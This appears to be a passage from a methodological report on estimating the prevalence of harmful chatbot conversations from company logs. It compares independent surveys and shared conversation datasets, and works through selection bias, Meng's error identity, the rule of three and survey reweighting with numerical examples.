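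One solution is to concentrate on the records most likely to be misses. *Counting the Uncounted* (Rafe and Das, 2026) estimated how many of 5,018,079 Texas police crash reports mentioned that someone involved was pregnant. A text search found 6,840 candidates, which a model then read. The model also read about 500,000 of the other reports to estimate how many the search had missed. Without seeing the model's answers, people checked a sample chosen to cover its whole range of confidence. The final estimate was 5,467 reports (95% confidence interval 5,306 to 5,577), or about 1 in 900, which is close to the rate in the example. A model with a specificity of 99% would have wrongly flagged about 50,000 reports if it had read them all. Manipulation or delusion, though, would be much harder than pregnancy to find by searching for particular words.

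Pinterest instead uses a risk score to choose its sample. Posts with higher scores are more likely to be included, and Pinterest weights each result to correct the imbalance. People check a random part of that sample, so the error rates come from the same day's traffic. A chatbot developer could do the same with conversations that its labelling model scored as suspicious but did not flag.

Sharma and colleagues checked Claude's labels against a human's on 50 English-language conversations, choosing extra ones that the model had rated severe. Claude Opus 4.5 matched the human's rating on a four-point scale 74% of the time and was within one point 96% of the time. Without weights to correct for the extra severe cases, these percentages don't give the error rates for ordinary traffic, and 50 conversations are too few to measure a specificity near 99%. The researchers did less to validate the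 labels for actual harm because such cases were so rare.

Privacy need not rule out such checks. Anthropic already lets a small number of employees see conversations for limited purposes, including audits of its safety systems. It could ask authorised staff to read a larger selection, then publish how many conversations the staff and the model each judged harmful or harmless, and how it chose the conversations. Outsiders could then correct the prevalence estimate without seeing the conversations, although they would have to trust the staff's judgements.

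## Independent measurements to compare with company logs

Even when a company's staff check its labels by reading conversations, outsiders depend on the company's account of its own data. Researchers can independently test parts of that account by surveying the public about how they use AI, or by collecting conversations that users have agreed to share. A good survey can represent the whole population, but it doesn't include the conversations themselves. Collected conversations come only from people willing to share them.

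### A national survey of AI at work

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared a survey of American workers with usage logs from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. One of the researchers, David Deming, also co-wrote OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT.

Their data came from the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. About 5,000 people took part in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. The survey company Qualtrics recruited them from a panel of about 15 million people who are paid to answer questionnaires. The panel is not a random sample of the country, so Qualtrics aimed its invitations to match the population by age, education, income and other characteristics. The researchers then weighted the answers to match the Current Population Survey, a large government survey of employment.

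The sample was fairly close to the government figures even before weighting. The correlation between the two surveys' occupation shares was 0.85, although Qualtrics had not selected people by occupation. Earnings, industries and college majors were also similar. One difference was the unemployment share, which was 7.5% in the unweighted sample and 3.4% in the government survey.

A sample can match the population on jobs and pay and still give a wrong estimate of AI use, because people who answer online questionnaires for money may be more comfortable with chatbots than most people. But earlier work by three of the researchers found that the survey's figure for ChatGPT use was close to those from other surveys. One of those surveys recruited people from randomly chosen addresses and included people without internet access, much like the survey that best matched the official vaccination figures.

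Bick and colleagues asked each worker's occupation and showed them only the ten most important activities for that occupation, because nobody could answer questions about thousands of possible tasks. The activities came from O*NET, a US government database of what each job involves. Workers selected the activities they performed, then the ones for which they regularly used AI. The researchers grouped the activities into 332 types of task and calculated each type's share of all AI-assisted tasks.

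*Where can AI be used?* (2026) used log data from three companies: OpenAI's Signals figures from February 2026, Anthropic's figures from March 2025 and data from a Microsoft study of Copilot. All three companies had used a language model to match conversations to O*NET activities. The paper reports that Anthropic used Claude, Microsoft used GPT-4o and OpenAI used GPT-5 mini.

| Sources compared | Correlation of task shares | Rank correlation |
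|---|---|---|
| Survey and ChatGPT | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| Survey and Claude | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| Survey and Copilot | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| ChatGPT and Claude | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| ChatGPT and Copilot | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| Claude and Copilot | 0.08 | 0.62 |

None of the ordinary correlations reached 0.4. AI use was also more concentrated in some sources than in others. The ten most common types of task made up 46% of use in the Claude data, 53% in the ChatGPT data and 61% in the Copilot data, but only 22% in the survey.

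The rank correlations are higher because they ignore how large each share is. The order of tasks from most to least common was moderately similar across the sources, and the shares differed mostly for a few very common tasks.

### Why the survey and the logs disagree

For each company, a single type of task accounted for at least half of the squared difference between the survey and the company's data. For ChatGPT, that task was "Edit written materials or documents", which made up 15.1% of use in OpenAI's data and 0.1% in the survey.

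The survey figure understates how often workers use AI to edit, because only 2.4% of American workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists editing as a separate task. For most others, O*NET treats editing as part of a larger task, such as preparing a report or drafting a legal document. A lawyer who used ChatGPT to tidy up a contract would probably report using AI for drafting legal documents, while a model that saw only the chat might label it as editing.

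Bick and colleagues give the example of an economics professor who asks a chatbot to help analyse data. In O*NET's terms, the professor is researching a topic in their field. A model that doesn't know the user's occupation could easily choose a general category for data analysis, which O*NET does not list among an economics professor's tasks. The researchers think much of the disagreement arises this way, with chats from many occupations being assigned to a few general categories.

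The survey and the logs also measure different things. Bick and colleagues express a task's share of chats as:

c = (ω × a × n) / C

Here ω is the task's share of all work, a is the share of workers doing the task who use AI for it, n is the number of chats it takes to get help with the task once, and C is the total number of chats. The survey measures only ω and a.

Suppose task A makes up 10% of work and 20% of the people who do it use AI, while task B makes up 5% of work and 40% use AI. Multiplying the two figures gives 2% for each task, so they have equal shares in the survey. If task A takes one chat and task B takes five, task B's share of the logs will be five times as large as task A's, even though both measurements are correct. OpenAI's data are especially sensitive to this because the company counts individual messages.

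Fine distinctions between similar tasks do not seem to explain all of the disagreement, because some of it remains in broader categories. When Bick and colleagues reduced the 332 types to nine, the survey's correlation with ChatGPT rose from 0.11 to 0.58 and with Claude from 0.34 to 0.56, but with Copilot only from 0.10 to 0.20. Nine categories are too few to measure these correlations precisely.

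Biased samples may partly explain the low agreement with the survey. The ChatGPT and Claude data left out employer accounts, and people may choose different chatbots for different kinds of work. Bick and colleagues could not measure how much this mattered. Problems with classification could also have lowered the agreement, so the comparison does not show whether the companies' samples were biased.

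Researchers could separate the causes by surveying people who also share their chat histories. They could label the chats twice, once from the text alone and once from the text and the user's occupation. If the second set of labels came much closer to the survey answers, classification would be the main problem. Otherwise, sampling would be a more likely cause.

Safety comparisons would face the same difficulty. If 5% of survey respondents said a chatbot had made them feel worse, and a company labelled 0.1% of conversations as harmful, both figures could be right. The survey would count people by their own judgement, over whatever period they remembered, while the company would count conversations by a model's judgement.

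### The AI Observatory

Researchers from Stanford, MIT and other institutions launched the AI Observatory in August 2026. The project relies on conversations instead of surveys. In *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Guo quotes Anka Reuel, one of the project's leaders, as saying of the companies' own reports, "There is no independent source to corroborate it."

The project combined seven existing datasets collected with users' consent. Together they hold 24,521 conversations between about 5,000 people and 52 models, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, from 2023 to 2025. This lets researchers compare products, which they cannot do with a single company's report. But the average is only about 470 conversations per model, and a harm that occurred in 1 in 10,000 conversations would be expected to appear two or three times in the whole collection.

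The Observatory found that Anthropic's filter for work-related conversations would drop about 48% of the collection. The filter makes sense in a study of the economy, where conversations about a divorce or a novel are irrelevant. But the results would be misleading if someone reused them to describe the safety of all conversations.

Suppose 50 conversations in a collection of 25,000 are harmful, and 45 of those are personal. The true prevalence is 0.2%. If a work filter makes no labelling errors and removes 12,000 personal conversations, including those 45, the remaining 13,000 contain 5 harmful ones. The apparent prevalence falls by about four fifths, to 0.04%.

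Other companies' data suggest that such a filter could remove even more. Google classifies only 14% of conversational use of its AI products as work-related, so a filter using its definition would drop 86%. Google's figure may differ from the Observatory's because the two define work differently, or because people who contribute to research datasets use chatbots for work more than others do.

### A year of conversations from one panel

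Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* is a much larger independent collection. Its 73,852 panel members, all in the United States, volunteered their ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026. The published figures cover 65,689 adults and 3.4 million conversations, an average of about one per adult per week.

People chose to join this panel, so it may lack the people who are most private about their chats. Its size does not correct for that, as the Facebook vaccination survey showed. How well the panel represents American ChatGPT users depends on how the researchers recruited people and whether they weighted the results.

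The panel has information that companies' logs often lack. For example, the researchers know which users are parents, and found that mothers asked about a child's health 2.6 times as often as fathers. The data cover a full year, so they also show seasonal changes. Questions about schoolwork rose in late August, dipped at Thanksgiving and fell by half over the winter break. If a company's published monthly figures for American users showed no such drop, an outsider would have good reason to question the figures.

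The Rutgers figures also show how much a definition can matter. One report found that 10.2% of conversations were mainly about health and medicine. Another found that 22% were about health when a classifier read every conversation and counted emotional support. Emotional support made up 20% of those health conversations, so excluding it would still leave about 17.6% of all conversations. The rest of the gap must come from other differences in what the researchers counted or how the models labelled it. If one figure had come from OpenAI and the other from Rutgers, an outsider might have attributed the gap to the sample.

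The panel is large enough to test some claims about rare harms. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of users active in a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If all 65,689 adults were active in the same week, about 46 would show these signs at that rate, and random variation would usually put the count between 33 and 59. Rutgers could look for the same signs using OpenAI's definition and compare the results.

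A matching panel result would only moderately support OpenAI's figure, because people in a mental health crisis may be less likely to join or stay in a research panel, and false positives could offset the missing cases. But a result ten times higher than OpenAI's, confirmed by people reading the conversations, would be hard to explain by panel selection alone.

A language model assigned the subject labels using only the user's messages in each conversation. Those messages may be enough to detect distress, but a researcher would also need ChatGPT's replies to learn whether it encouraged a delusion or advised the person to get help.

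### WildChat and its heavy users

*WildChat* (2024), the public collection on which Anthropic's partners tested their questions, offered free access to OpenAI's models through the website Hugging Face to users who agreed to share their conversations. The conversations average 2.52 exchanges, and only 3.7% have more than ten, so harms that develop gradually over a long conversation would be hard to study with this collection.

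Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared a later version of WildChat with conversations from randomly sampled users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024. The mix of tasks and subjects in WildChat most closely resembled that of Copilot's heaviest users. Generating text rose from 6.1% of Copilot tasks at the start of the study to 11.6% at the end, and from 22.8% to 55.3% of tasks in WildChat.

A small number of sources can dominate WildChat. Hicke and Tomlinson identified users by scrambled IP addresses and removed those that probably belonged to shared networks, which were fewer than 0.2% of the addresses but accounted for about a fifth of the conversations. From late 2024, the data also contain huge spikes of near-identical prompts for tasks such as translation that look automated, so the researchers excluded everything from September 2024 onwards. Someone who used the full dataset to study trends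 could mistake one person's program for a change in how the public uses AI.

*AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) found that more than a third of over 500,000 English conversations in WildChat's first release involved generating fiction, including role-play, fan fiction and erotica. Heavy users dominated this activity, and one requested more than 30 versions of the same story. A classifier that mistakes violent stories for real threats would produce many more false alarms on WildChat than on a dataset of office work.

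Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes public datasets as skewed towards casual use. This and the finding about heavy users can both be true because they rest on different comparisons. WildChat may look casual next to Claude's traffic, which includes a lot of programming, and intensive next to Bing Copilot, where about half or more of the tasks were simple factual questions. Bing Copilot isn't a neutral standard either, because it was one company's product, attached to a search engine, and Microsoft controlled the data. The comparison shows that WildChat differs from Copilot, but not how far either one is from AI use in general.

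### Conversations that people publish

Users of most chatbots can create a public link to a conversation. In *SHARECHAT*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) searched for these links in the Internet Archive, which saves copies of web pages, and gathered 142,808 conversations held between April 2023 and October 2025 on ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude.

These users did not know during the conversation that researchers would read it. Yan and colleagues see this as an advantage over datasets such as WildChat, where people may behave better because they know they are being watched. But users introduce bias later, when they decide what to publish. They may share a clever answer or a shocking failure, and they have good reasons to keep a conversation about an illness or a crime private. The dataset also lacks any conversation whose link the Internet Archive did not save.

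OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.9% of users' messages in ShareChat, compared with 6.05% in WildChat. People may avoid publishing toxic messages, so the lower rate doesn't show that people in general send fewer of them than WildChat suggests. ChatGPT accounts for 72% of ShareChat's conversations and Claude for only 0.7% (946 conversations), so an overall figure for ShareChat mostly describes published ChatGPT conversations.

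### Donated histories

Researchers can also ask users to download and donate their past conversations. Donors usually wrote the messages without expecting to share them, and a long history can show how one person's use changes. In the 300 histories studied in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, the share of conversations in which users followed a suggestion the model initiated quadrupled over time. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) argues that such records reflect natural behaviour much better than laboratory experiments do, although the records aren't designed to show whether a chatbot caused a change in the user.

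Companies can recruit donors on a larger scale. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) uses more than 1.1 million prompts from the ChatGPT and Gemini histories of 2,626 Americans, whom the company Measure Protocol recruited and paid. The histories cover July to October 2025. Payment may attract people who would not volunteer out of interest in research, but those who most want to keep their chats private can still refuse.

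Selection is a greater problem when donors choose individual conversations. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), a study of companion chatbots, began with 553 transcripts donated by users of Replika and Character.AI. The researchers acknowledge that users chose what to share. They also removed transcripts that were too short, along with role-play unconnected to the user's real identity, leaving 145. This filtering suited a study of how chatbots respond to vulnerable people, but the remaining transcripts cannot be used to estimate how often vulnerable people use these products. The transcripts also lacked users' settings for their Character.AI companions, so the researchers could not tell how much a character's design affected its replies.

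Even a small, self-selected set of donations can show that a harm occurs, since one genuine case is enough.

### Benchmarks for users, countries and ages

The shared collections are themselves samples, so they also need population benchmarks. The best available benchmarks describe who uses AI. *Just 16% of Americans Believe AI Will Positively Impact Society* (Novak, 2026) reports a June 2026 poll by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. In the poll, 44% of American adults said they used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Copilot, 8% Grok, 6% Claude and 3% Character.AI.

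Pew counts people, whereas companies usually count accounts. The Decoder's *New data from OpenAI and Anthropic* notes OpenAI's warning that its weekly user count could be slightly too high because one person may have several accounts or devices. An outsider who found more accounts than the survey implied would have to allow for duplicates.

Estimates of how often people use AI are less consistent. About a quarter of adults in Pew's poll used chatbots daily. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* reports that, in polling by Epoch AI and Ipsos, the share using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. Pew's June figure is higher than Epoch AI's August figure even though Pew's category sounds stricter. Differences in wording or recruitment could explain this. A company figure between the two would be compatible with the polls, but they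 would not confirm it.

The blog post *No, everyone is not using AI for everything* (yegg, 2026) cites Gallup polling in which 81% of Generation Z used AI at least rarely and 19% never did. The Harvard Gazette (2025) reported that people aged 18 to 25 sent nearly half of ChatGPT's messages. Gallup's figures can't directly check that finding because they measure how many young people use AI, not how many messages they send. OpenAI publishes its Signals figures by region, age group and type of task, so a survey that estimated message counts for the same age groups could provide a proper test.

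Auditors can check the share of paying users in a company's sample against payment records. Illingworth (2026), in *Everyone Says They Use AI. Almost Nobody Pays For It*, cites card data from PNC Bank showing that about 2% of American households pay for an AI subscription. Bank of America's figure for its customers was about 3%. If half the accounts in a company's sample of American users were paid, these figures would suggest that the sample overrepresented paying users, unless the product had an unusually high proportion of subscribers.

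Web traffic can provide a monthly measure of chatbot use without relying on people's memories. The OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* describes a method based on estimated visits to chatbot websites. Outsiders could compare country-level estimates, where available, with the mix of countries in a company's sample. The method focuses on web interfaces, so it may miss people who use a phone app or an assistant built into office software.

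Tracking people's browsing produces more detail but has similar gaps. In a study of web pages Americans visited, the Pew Research Center (2025) acknowledged that its data excluded apps and login-only pages, and might miss work devices. These are some of the main places where people use chatbots.

None of these sources provides a population benchmark for how common a particular harm is in chatbot conversations. An outsider can check whether a sample has a plausible mix of users, but a sample with the right mix could still lack the conversations in which people came to harm. The table separates sources that describe a population from collections that can provide examples and rough comparisons.

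| Source | Type of evidence | What it can check | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew poll, in Novak | Population survey | Users of each chatbot | Counts people, not conversations |
| Epoch AI/Ipsos polling, in Edelman | Population survey | Users, by frequency of use | Differs from Pew's results |
| Gallup poll, in yegg | Population survey | Ages: use among Generation Z | Does not count messages |
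| Bick and colleagues | Population survey | Users, ages and work topics | Task categories do not match those in logs |
| Bank records, in Illingworth | Payment data | Users who pay | Covers households or bank customers, not accounts |
| OECD | Web traffic estimates | Users, and countries where figures exist | May miss apps and built-in assistants |
| Rutgers University | Opt-in panel | Topics and ages; possibly signs of harm in users' messages | People chose to join |
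| AI Observatory, in Guo | Combined datasets | Topics; whether a harm occurs | Few conversations for each model |
| WildChat, in Hicke and Tomlinson | Free service with consent | Topics; whether a harm occurs | Heavy users, fiction and automated prompts |
| ShareChat, in Yan and colleagues | Published conversations | Topics; whether a harm occurs | Users chose what to publish |
| Donated histories, as in *Bowling with ChatGPT* | Volunteers' records | Topics and changes over time; whether a harm occurs | Small groups of willing donors |

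## How missing conversations bias an estimate, and when reweighting helps

The bias that missing conversations cause in a prevalence estimate depends on how likely harmful conversations are to enter the sample compared with harmless ones. We assume here that the labelling model makes no mistakes, to keep this bias separate from labelling error.

### From inclusion rates to an estimate

An inclusion rate is the share of some kind of conversation that ends up in the sample. Let r₁ be the inclusion rate of harmful conversations and r₀ that of harmless ones. A population of N conversations with a prevalence of p has pN harmful conversations and (1 − p)N harmless ones. The sample therefore contains r₁pN harmful and r₀(1 − p)N harmless conversations. Dividing the harmful ones by the total gives the prevalence in the sample, and N cancels out:

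pₛ = p r₁ / (p r₁ + (1 − p) r₀)

Suppose a company holds 25 million conversations, of which 50,000, or 0.2%, are harmful. It samples 250,000 of them, but a harmful conversation is half as likely to enter the sample as a harmless one, perhaps because the company leaves out banned accounts. Only the ratio of the two rates affects the result, so r₁ can be 0.5 and r₀ can be 1:

pₛ = (0.002 × 0.5) / (0.002 × 0.5 + 0.998 × 1) = 0.001001, or about 0.10%

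The sample contains about 250 harmful conversations, whereas a random sample would contain about 500. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.09% to 0.11%, so it excludes the true figure of 0.2%.

A smaller sample would be less misleading. If the company selected 5,000 conversations in the same way, it would expect to find about 5 harmful ones, and the interval would run from 0.03% to 0.23%, which includes the true rate. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) uses the term "Big Data Paradox" for the way a larger biased sample makes people more confident in a wrong estimate.

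When a harm is rare, the estimate is close to the true prevalence multiplied by r₁/r₀. Halving the inclusion rate of harmful conversations therefore halves the estimate, whether the true figure is 0.2% or 0.002%. The effect is milder for common categories. If half of all conversations were about work and these were half as likely to be sampled as other conversations, the estimate would be 33% instead of 50%.

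### A tiny correlation and a large error

Meng derived an identity that splits the error of any sample average into three parts:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population in the sample, σ is the standard deviation of the property being measured, and ρ is the correlation between being in the sample and having the property. For a yes-or-no property such as harm, σ is √(p(1 − p)). To calculate ρ, someone with the full log would score each of the 25 million conversations 1 or 0 for whether it was in the sample and 1 or 0 for whether it was harmful, then correlate the two columns.

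In the example, f is 1%, so the middle term is √99, or 9.95. The standard deviation is √(0.002 × 0.998), or 0.0447. A correlation of −0.00225 then produces the whole error:

−0.00225 × 9.95 × 0.0447 = −0.0010, or −0.1 percentage points

The example's correlation of −0.002 would count as no relationship at all in most research, but it is about 11 times as large as random selection from 25 million conversations would typically produce (about 0.0002 in either direction). Meng shows that when a property is rare, the correlation can't fall far below zero. Even if the company had left out every harmful conversation, ρ would have been only −0.0045.

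The identity also gives an effective sample size, meaning the size of a random sample that would typically have the same error:

n_eff = f / ((1 − f) × ρ²) = 0.0101 / 0.00225² ≈ 2,000

The company's 250,000 conversations are thus no better for estimating prevalence than 2,000 random ones. They may be worse in practice, because a researcher with 2,000 random conversations would find about four harmful ones and report an interval from 0.05% to 0.5%, which is wide enough to show how uncertain the estimate is.

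Meng developed the identity partly to explain the polls before the 2016 American presidential election. In a large survey from that year, he found a correlation of about −0.005 between answering and supporting Donald Trump. At that value, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, would be about as informative as a random sample of 400.

For usage logs, the ratio of inclusion rates is easier to interpret than ρ, which also depends on how much of the log the company samples. If the company in the example sampled 0.1% of its conversations instead of 1%, and harmful ones were still half as likely to be included, ρ would shrink to −0.0007 but the estimate would be just as wrong. An auditor who compared the two correlations might think the smaller sample was better.

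The sample alone is not enough to calculate either quantity, because it contains only conversations that were selected and so has no direct information about what selection depended on. Meng could work out ρ for the election because the votes were eventually counted, but no such count exists for harmful conversations.

### What the vaccination surveys add

The COVID-19 vaccination campaign did provide one. Bradley and colleagues, including Meng, applied his identity to the Facebook survey that overestimated first-dose uptake by 17 points. They found a similar problem in the US Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey, which had about 75,000 responses per round. By May 2021 its estimate was 14 points too high, and its effective sample size was more than 99% smaller than the number of respondents.

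The errors of both surveys grew over the spring, which can happen even when people's willingness to answer stays the same. Suppose vaccinated people are always twice as likely to answer as unvaccinated people. When 5% of the population is vaccinated, the survey will show 9.5%, an error of 4.5 points. When 50% is vaccinated, it will show 67%, an error of 17 points. Bradley and colleagues point out that ρ can also rise without any change in each person's willingness to respond. Trends in a rare harm are distorted less, because a constant ratio of inclusion rates multiplies every low prevalence by about the same factor, which preserves proportional changes.

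Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who designed the Facebook survey, defend it on similar grounds in *Big data, big problems*. They accept that it overestimated vaccination but argue that an effective sample size of about 10 or 20 is the wrong way to judge it. They built the survey to detect local changes quickly, which required many responses. By early May 2021, its ranking of the states by vaccination rate had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of about 0.8 with the official ranking. Even in late March, when the two rankings agreed poorly, a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states as accurately as the survey did.

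Bradley and colleagues reply that the survey exaggerated how fast vaccination was growing, so its trends were biased too. Both sides are right about different uses of the data. An effective sample size applies to one question, so a survey can be nearly useless for estimating a national percentage but still useful for ranking states. If a company's sample halved the apparent prevalence of harm in every country, it would still rank the countries correctly. But this requires the ratio of inclusion rates to be similar in every country, which an outsider would have to take on trust.

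Reinhart and Tibshirani also object that the identity cannot distinguish a sampling problem from wrong answers. With usage logs, comparing an estimate with the true count would likewise combine the effects of selection and labelling error in a single number.

Small surveys can also be biased. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with official vaccination rates for people aged 18 to 59. In 29 of them the estimate differed significantly from the official rate, and the median error across all 34 was 9.8 percentage points. Two of three other small or medium-sized American surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked also missed the benchmark. A large sample doesn't cause the bias, but it narrows the confidence interval, so readers lose a sign that the estimate could be far off. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) reports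 that in India, a survey with a median of 25,000 responses was less accurate than one with 2,700.

### When a sample contains no harmful conversations

A finding of zero cases depends even more on which conversations could have entered the sample. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule of three to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. The rule puts the upper 95% limit for the true rate at 3/n, where n is the sample size.

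For 250,000 conversations the limit is 3/250,000, or 12 per million. That figure assumes that harmful conversations were as likely to enter the sample as harmless ones. If they were half as likely, a sample with no cases would be compatible with twice as much harm, and the limit would be 24 per million. In general it is:

upper limit = 3 / (n × r₁/r₀)

If the company excluded a product, r₁ is zero for harmful conversations on that product, so the formula divides by zero and gives no upper limit. Suppose a consumer chat service carries 80% of a company's conversations, the API carries the other 20%, and the company samples only the chat service. Finding no harmful conversations in the sample limits the rate on the chat service to 12 per million. If 1 in 1,000 API conversations were harmful, the rate across the whole company would be at least 200 per million, but the sample would be the same.

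Excluding data after sampling has the same effect. Anthropic withheld descriptions of how users had got around its safeguards, so a research partner who found no such descriptions could not have concluded that users rarely did this.

### Several conversations from one user

The rule of three also assumes that conversations are independent. Conversations by the same person tend to resemble one another, so a sample with many from each user contains less information than a sample of the same size with one from each user.

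Suppose the 250,000 conversations come from 50,000 users who contributed five each. If all five of a user's conversations were always alike, either all harmful or all harmless, reading one would reveal the other four. The sample would be worth 50,000 conversations, and the upper limit after zero cases would be 60 per million instead of 12. If a user's conversations were no more alike than those of strangers, nothing would be lost. Survey statisticians handle the cases in between with this formula:

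n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)c)

Here m is the number of conversations per user, and c measures how alike a user's conversations are, from 0 (no more alike than chance) to 1 (identical). If m is 5 and c is 0.1, the effective sample size is about 179,000 and the limit is 17 per million. A company could publish m and c without revealing anything about individual users.

This effective sample size differs from Meng's because it accounts only for random error. In the running example, setting c to 1 would widen the confidence interval to between 0.07% and 0.13%. The interval would be more realistic, but it would still be centred on half the true prevalence and exclude the true value of 0.2%.

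A company can avoid the repetition by taking one conversation from each user, but then heavy users have too little influence on the result. It can correct this by weighting each conversation by its user's total number of conversations. This reweighting works because the company knows exactly how its rule changed each conversation's chance of selection.

### Reweighting a sample from two countries

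Outsiders more often don't know each conversation's chance of being sampled, so they have to reweight using population benchmarks instead. Suppose 60% of the 25 million conversations come from Country A, where the prevalence is 0.10%, and 40% come from Country B, where it is 0.35%. The overall prevalence is 0.6 × 0.10% + 0.4 × 0.35%, or 0.20%.

The company's sample contains too many conversations from country A. Within each country, however, harmful and harmless conversations are equally likely to enter it.

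| | Country A | Country B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the population | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| Conversations in the sample | 200,000 | 50,000 | 250,000 |
| Share of the sample | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Harmful conversations in the sample | 200 | 175 | 375 |
| Weight | 0.75 | 2 | |
| Conversations after weighting | 150,000 | 100,000 | 250,000 |
| Harmful conversations after weighting | 150 | 350 | 500 |

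Without weights, the estimate is 375 out of 250,000, or 0.15%. A researcher who knows each country's share of the population can correct it in three steps:

1. Divide each country's share of the population by its share of the sample. For country A this is 60/80, or 0.75, and for country B it is 40/20, or 2.
2. Multiply each country's conversations, harmful and harmless, by its weight.
3. Add up the results and divide the weighted harmful conversations by the weighted total.

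The new estimate is 500 out of 250,000, or 0.20%, which is correct. The researcher needed to know only the mix of countries, not either country's true prevalence.

The correction makes the estimate somewhat less precise, because 50,000 conversations from country B now do the work of 100,000. The statistician Leslie Kish's formula for this loss divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights:

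n_eff = 250,000² / (200,000 × 0.75² + 50,000 × 2²) = 200,000

The weighted sample is about as precise as 200,000 random conversations. That is a small loss of precision in exchange for removing an error of a quarter, but the loss would be much larger if country B had only 500 conversations in the sample, because each would then count 200 times.

Reweighting is most reliable when the company set the unequal chances of selection itself, as Pinterest does when it samples posts by risk score. According to Dobi and colleagues, the sampling formula includes a small constant so that every post in the frame has some chance of selection, even if its risk score is low or missing. If the risk scores become less accurate, the confidence interval may widen, but the estimate should remain unbiased. Pinterest can correct for the unequal chances because it recorded them, whereas an outsider who has only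 a list of countries must assume that nothing besides country affected selection.

### When harm affects selection within each country

That assumption can fail even when the country totals are correct. Suppose the company corrects its sample so that exactly 60% of the conversations come from country A and 40% from country B, but within each country, harmful conversations are now half as likely to be included in the sample as harmless ones.

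| | Country A | Country B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the sample | 150,000 | 100,000 | 250,000 |
| Harmful conversations in a fair sample | 150 | 350 | 500 |
| Harmful conversations in this sample | 75 | 175 | 250 |
| Weight | 1 | 1 | |
| Estimated prevalence | 0.05% | 0.175% | 0.10% |

Each country's share of the sample matches its share of the population, so both weights are 1 and reweighting changes nothing. The estimate remains 0.10%, half the true figure. Adding age groups would not help if harmful conversations were also half as likely as others to enter the sample within each age group.

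If the sample had both faults, with 80% of its conversations from country A and half the harmful ones missing, the unweighted estimate would be 0.075%. Weighting by country would raise it to 0.10%, which is closer to the true rate but still only half of it. Weighting can also make an estimate worse. If 80% of the conversations came from country B instead, the overrepresentation of the country with the higher harmful rate would partly offset the missing cases, and the unweighted estimate would be 0.15%. Correcting the country mix would lower it to 0.10%, further from the true rate.

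Reweighting removes the bias if harmful and harmless conversations within each group are equally likely to enter the sample (r₁ = r₀). A group can be a country, an age group, or whatever combination the researcher uses. Hartman and Huang (2022), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Survey Weights*, call assumptions of this kind "strong and untestable", although researchers can test some of their consequences. They stress that matching the sample to the population on the weighted characteristics does not show that the assumption holds.

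Reweighting assumes that, within each group, the missing conversations resemble the included ones. Whether that is plausible depends on why they are missing. If a company undersampled one country because a server there had failed for a week, weighting by country would probably fix most of the problem, because the failure would have affected harmful and harmless conversations alike. Excluding people who opted out of data use is harder to judge. Two users of the same age and country may differ in how much they value privacy, and the one who discusses suicidal thoughts may be more likely to opt out. Excluding banned accounts clearly violates the assumption in a study of misuse, because misuse led to the bans.

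Reweighting also requires the sample to include members of every group in the population. *Kpop* (2021), a paper on survey weighting, points out that the method is otherwise undefined. If business customers made up 40% of conversations and the company excluded them all, their weight would be 40/0. A researcher could give consumer conversations extra weight to fill the gap, but only by assuming that businesses experience the same harms at the same rate as consumers.

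### How well reweighting works in practice

Elections and vaccination campaigns provide rare chances to check a weighted estimate against a true total. In most of these cases, weighting reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

Hartman and Huang reweighted two state polls from October 2020 by age, gender, race or ethnicity, education, party and whether respondents were born-again Christians. In Michigan, reweighting reduced the Democratic lead from 7.3 points to 4.6, and the Democrats won by 2.8. In North Carolina, it turned a Democratic lead of 0.7 points into a Republican lead of 0.4, and the Republicans won by 1.4. Reweighting removed at least half of the error in both states. The remaining error could be due to chance, since each poll had fewer than 800 respondents.

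The Household Pulse survey had so many respondents that random sampling error was negligible. People with no education beyond high school made up 14% of its respondents in late March 2021 but 39% of American adults, and weighting raised their share of the survey to 39%. The survey also weighted by race, age, sex and state, yet it still overestimated vaccination by more than ten percentage points in late May. Bradley and colleagues suggest that it may have had too few rural residents or the wrong balance of political views, neither of which the survey weighted for.

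They also weighted the much smaller and more accurate Axios–Ipsos survey by age and gender alone, to roughly imitate the Facebook survey's weights. It then overestimated by 2 points, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey at the time. How each survey recruited people therefore mattered more than which variables were used for weighting.

The same problem appeared in the 2024 Cooperative Election Study, for which the polling company YouGov matched 60,000 respondents to a target group of American adults on characteristics such as gender and race. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, found that the matched sample still had too few Trump voters. After allowing for turnout, the correlation between being in the survey and voting for Trump was −0.0030, not far from the −0.0045 Meng found for 2016. In Texas, the 4,222 respondents gave an estimate of Trump's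 vote share about as accurate as a random sample of 19 people would, although that calculation included respondents who might not have voted.

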